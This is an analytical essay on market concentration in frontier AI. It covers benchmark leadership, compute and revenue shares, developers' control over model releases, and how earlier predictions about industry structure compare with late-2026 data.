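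Harder tests separate models more clearly, but no model leads on all of them. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that six models from five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot) each led at least one of its nine tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did best at working in a computer terminal, although its overall score was 12 points below the leader's.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore count as frontier developers by almost any standard, and Meta and Moonshot by a looser one. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that used to be xAI, has enough chips to be a frontier developer but led none of the nine tests. Adding SpaceXAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba would bring the number of frontier developers to nine.

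The top-ranked AI model changes often. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. This counts models, so the lead can change without moving to another company. For example, Epoch AI lists o1 as the record holder after o1-mini, and o3-pro after o3, all made by OpenAI. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by one point in 2026, putting Anthropic at the top for the first time since 2024.

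By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index with scores of 169, and Google's best model had 166. Every model that has led the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### Who supplies the computing power

Power over the supply of frontier AI depends on who has the chips, the customers and the right to sell a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five American developers used for research and for serving customers at the end of 2025. Capacity is measured in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The last column shows each developer's share squared, and these squares add up to a Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration.

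| Developer | Capacity (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| **Total** | **6,127,000** | **100%** | **2,219** |

An index of 2,219 is above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, but any five companies would exceed that threshold, so the result mostly reflects the decision to count only five. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working AI capacity at roughly 16 million H100 equivalents. The five developers used about 38 per cent of that, so they would add only about 320 points (0.38² × 2,219) to a worldwide index.

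The estimates are also uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between AI labs and other businesses. If Google DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its 90 per cent range and the other four were at the bottom of theirs, the index would be about 2,800. The figures are nearly a year old and measure computing capacity rather than sales.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter, which would add about 625 points (25²) to a worldwide concentration index of owners, nearly twice what all five developers together would add to an index of users.

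OpenAI and Anthropic may soon use a much larger share of the world's computing capacity. If they together have 20 per cent now and quadruple their supply each year while the world's supply triples, their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 per cent within five. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also projected that use would concentrate in the leading companies. Both projections depend on continued enormous investment.

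### Who has the customers

Revenue is harder to compare because Google and Meta earn most of theirs from other products. Among companies that mainly sell AI, the Americans are far ahead. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If those eight companies were the whole market, the two American ones would have about 91 per cent of the revenue.

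OpenAI has around one billion users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025 (Epoch AI, 2025). Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's, from an annual rate of $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion by the end of March. Share of revenue is a more meaningful measure than share of users, because one person can use several assistants and a company's agents may do as much work as thousands of casual users.

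Cloud companies also sell the developers' models to their customers, on terms that differ widely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that when a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing, counts the whole sale as its revenue and reportedly gives the cloud company about half of the gross profit. OpenAI received 20 per cent of what Microsoft earned from hosting its models until a renegotiation in April 2026, and has received none since. These terms affect who earns money from a model and who can move the chips that run it to other work.

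Nobody knows exactly how many firms host open-weight models, because hosts don't have to tell the developer. In 2025, more than a dozen companies sold access to Meta's Llama 3.3, and others ran it privately. But the best open-weight models in October were much weaker than the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis scored the top open-weight models at 32 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

### Who decides what the models do

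Users decide most of what AI does from day to day. They choose the tasks and can switch to another developer's model if they dislike the results. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list price, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. This supports Barnett's view that control is more widely spread than development, but users can choose only among the models that developers offer.

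Developers decide who gets a new model and when. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT customers would get it over the following days. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, as scaling01 notes, and selected partners got it on 7 April. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which scored about the same. If the staff's version was as good, they had a model of that standard about 15 weeks before the public did. That is twice as long as the typical model stays at the top of the public ranking.

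Chip suppliers can limit what developers do. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2 from SpaceX for up to $15 billion a year. It also rents chips from Google. Both suppliers make competing models and could decline to renew the leases, but they would then lose one of the largest customers in the industry.

Investors' power varies by company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can overrule every other shareholder, including on whether to publish a model's weights. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. The staff had more power in that dispute than the company's legal documents gave them,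 though they might have less if AI did most of their work.

Governments can override all of these groups, though usually only within narrow limits. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena forces a company to hand over information but doesn't let officials choose what a model does. The investigation could still influence models indirectly, since Anthropic said it might lead to changes in their design.

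The American export controls of June 2026 briefly cut off most users of Anthropic's best models. China's government requires companies to register public chatbots and censor their answers. Other governments have less leverage over American developers. Britain's safety institute, for example, could not make Anthropic submit its latest model for testing.

### Predictions and results

The arguments about each trait made predictions that we can now compare with these figures.

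| Trait | Prediction | Observation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copyability, for the owner** | An organisation staffed by copies of one AI outgrows all others | Three developers are within five points of each other, and the leading companies still employ thousands of people | Hasn't happened, but AI can't yet do every job, as the argument requires |
| **Copyability, for rivals** | Followers soon match the leader | Chinese models trail by seven months on average and have never led Epoch AI's index | Partly right; followers stay close but haven't overtaken |
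| **High training cost** | The market tips to one or two developers | At least three developers compete at the top | Right that there would be few, wrong so far about a monopoly |
| **Falling cost of a given capability** | New developers can enter a little behind the leader | Moonshot led one test, but six Chinese firms earn a tenth of what two American ones do | Right about entry; entrants have gained little of the revenue |
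| **High running cost** | Whoever owns the chips gains power | Five companies own 71 per cent of capacity and rent it to leading developers | Mostly right, though the renters have the top-ranked models |
| **Modularity** | Many suppliers share power | Several clouds sell the same models, and customers can switch; few companies make the models | Right for provision, wrong for development |
| **Low legibility** | The owner knows far more about a model than outsiders do | Outside reviewers see what developers allow them to see | Right, but disclosure laws could change this |

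The clearest failures are the predictions of a single winner. This isn't strong evidence against them, because most described what would happen once AI could replace human workers almost entirely. The successes aren't strong evidence either, because several of the predictions date from after 2022, when a few large companies already made the best models and rented their chips.

Predictions from trends have also failed, and more quickly. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends on Artificial Analysis' index and found that Google was already behind the best Chinese models, and that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. Four months later, Google had a model on 60 points, while the best Chinese model had scored 46 in October. Some of the reversal came from a change in Artificial Analysis' tests. The leader was 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model Artificial Analysis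 classed as open-weight, on the new tests, and 3 points ahead on the old ones. scaling01 had warned that this index was a poor guide to general ability and preferred Epoch AI's, on which Chinese models weren't catching up.

### Everyone builds nearly the same thing

Even the correct predictions are hard to attribute to the traits, because all the frontier developers build similar systems. Their models are all large transformers that are about equally easy to copy and hard to interpret.

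Suppose we want to estimate how much a trait x affects a developer's power y. The usual estimate is

b = cov(x, y) / var(x),

where cov(x, y) measures how far x and y vary together and var(x) measures how much x varies. If every developer's model is equally easy to copy, both are zero, and the formula gives 0/0. The trait could have an enormous effect or none. For example, copyability can't explain why OpenAI has a billion users and another developer has far fewer, but it might still explain why the industry as a whole differs from, say, shipbuilding.

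The designs do differ in some ways. Epoch AI measured how the time models take to begin answering grows with the length of the text they are given. For two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the delay grew with the square of the length, so a text ten times as long would take about a hundred times as long to process. For two Claude 5 models, it grew almost in proportion to the length, which could make Claude cheaper to use on very long documents. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both stayed near the top, so this difference evidently hasn't decided which of them leads.

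Size varies more. Kimi K3 is nearly twice as large as DeepSeek's V4, and Mythos is rumoured to have 10 trillion weights, more than three times as many as K3. But larger models cost more to train and run, so a model's size may be a result of its developer's wealth rather than a cause of it.

Computing capacity doesn't predict the order among the leading companies either. Anthropic had about a third less capacity than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet it had the top model on Artificial Analysis' index a year later. SpaceXAI had hundreds of thousands of chips and chose to rent many of them out. Chips seem to matter more for joining the leading group than for rank within it. Skilled researchers, good training data and luck could all explain the remaining differences in rank.

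### America and China

Comparing American and Chinese developers is more informative, because they build similar models under different conditions. The leading American developers can buy the best chips and mostly keep their weights private, while Chinese developers have restricted access to those chips and have published the weights of many of their best models.

Business strategy explains the difference in openness better than nationality does. Publishing weights helps a company with few chips reach customers it couldn't serve itself, and it attracts engineers who might not otherwise try its models. But companies change their minds, as Meta and Alibaba did when they kept newer models private. Moonshot published K3's weights but still hadn't released those of K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis tested it in October. These companies all kept using transformers when their policies changed.

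A shortage of chips can't fully explain openness, since Meta published Llama when it had one of the world's largest supplies. State policy may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish, but it evidently didn't stop Alibaba from keeping a model private.

The gap in capability is harder to explain. American developers have more money, better chips and a lead that brings in more customers, and each advantage helps produce the others. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A Chinese company with a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue couldn't match that spending even if the United States lifted every export control. But Chinese companies' revenue may be low partly because of the controls, if they caused the chip shortage that made Moonshot halt new subscriptions.

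Comparing Europe with China gives a rough check on how much access to chips matters. European companies can buy American chips much more freely than Chinese ones can, and scaling01 thinks Europe has the money and talent to compete but hasn't seriously tried. In October, Moonshot led at least one of Artificial Analysis' tests, and no European developer led any. So access to chips isn't enough, and a determined company can get fairly close to the frontier without the best ones. This suggests that strategy and investment are important too, but it doesn't show how much closer Moonshot would be if it could buy any chips it wanted.

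The real gap may also be larger than measured. scaling01 argues that American developers test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could hide about another month of their lead. scaling01 also argues that these developers were holding back their strongest models in July because of legal uncertainty.

### What changed as costs moved

Comparing the industry with itself over time also avoids the problem of identical designs. The basic design has changed little since GPT-4, but the cost of training a leading model has risen about tenfold, and the price of any given level of capability has fallen steeply.

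One company led in 2023 and at least three were close to the lead in late 2026, though high training costs alone should have reduced the number of leaders. A larger market is one likely reason. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about tenfold between early 2024 and September 2025. In the entry model, the number of companies depends on the ratio of revenue to fixed costs, so it can stay the same when both rise.

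Shorter leads are weaker evidence of competition than they look, because faster improvement in everyone's models would have shortened leads even if competition had stayed the same. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That is about 1.9 points in seven weeks, the median time that a model stays on top. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so the same rise would have taken them 16 weeks.

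Access to any given capability has widened quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged 2.5 times as much per token as for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Within three weeks it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point lower than Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15 per cent of the cost, so a small business that couldn't afford Astra in September could get much the same ability two months later.

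The best model has become more expensive to use. At the highest effort setting, an average task in Artificial Analysis' index cost $13.04 with Claude Fable 5.1 in October and $26.54 with Fable 5.2 in November, though cheaper settings exist. A wealthy customer can therefore still buy better results than a poor one, even though both get more for their money than they did a year ago.

Rising training costs haven't yet reduced the number of leaders, and falling prices have brought strong models to more people. We can't tell how much either trend affected power, because too much else changed in the same years, including chip supply, training methods and export laws. With only one AI industry to observe, we also can't see what would have happened if training had stayed cheap.
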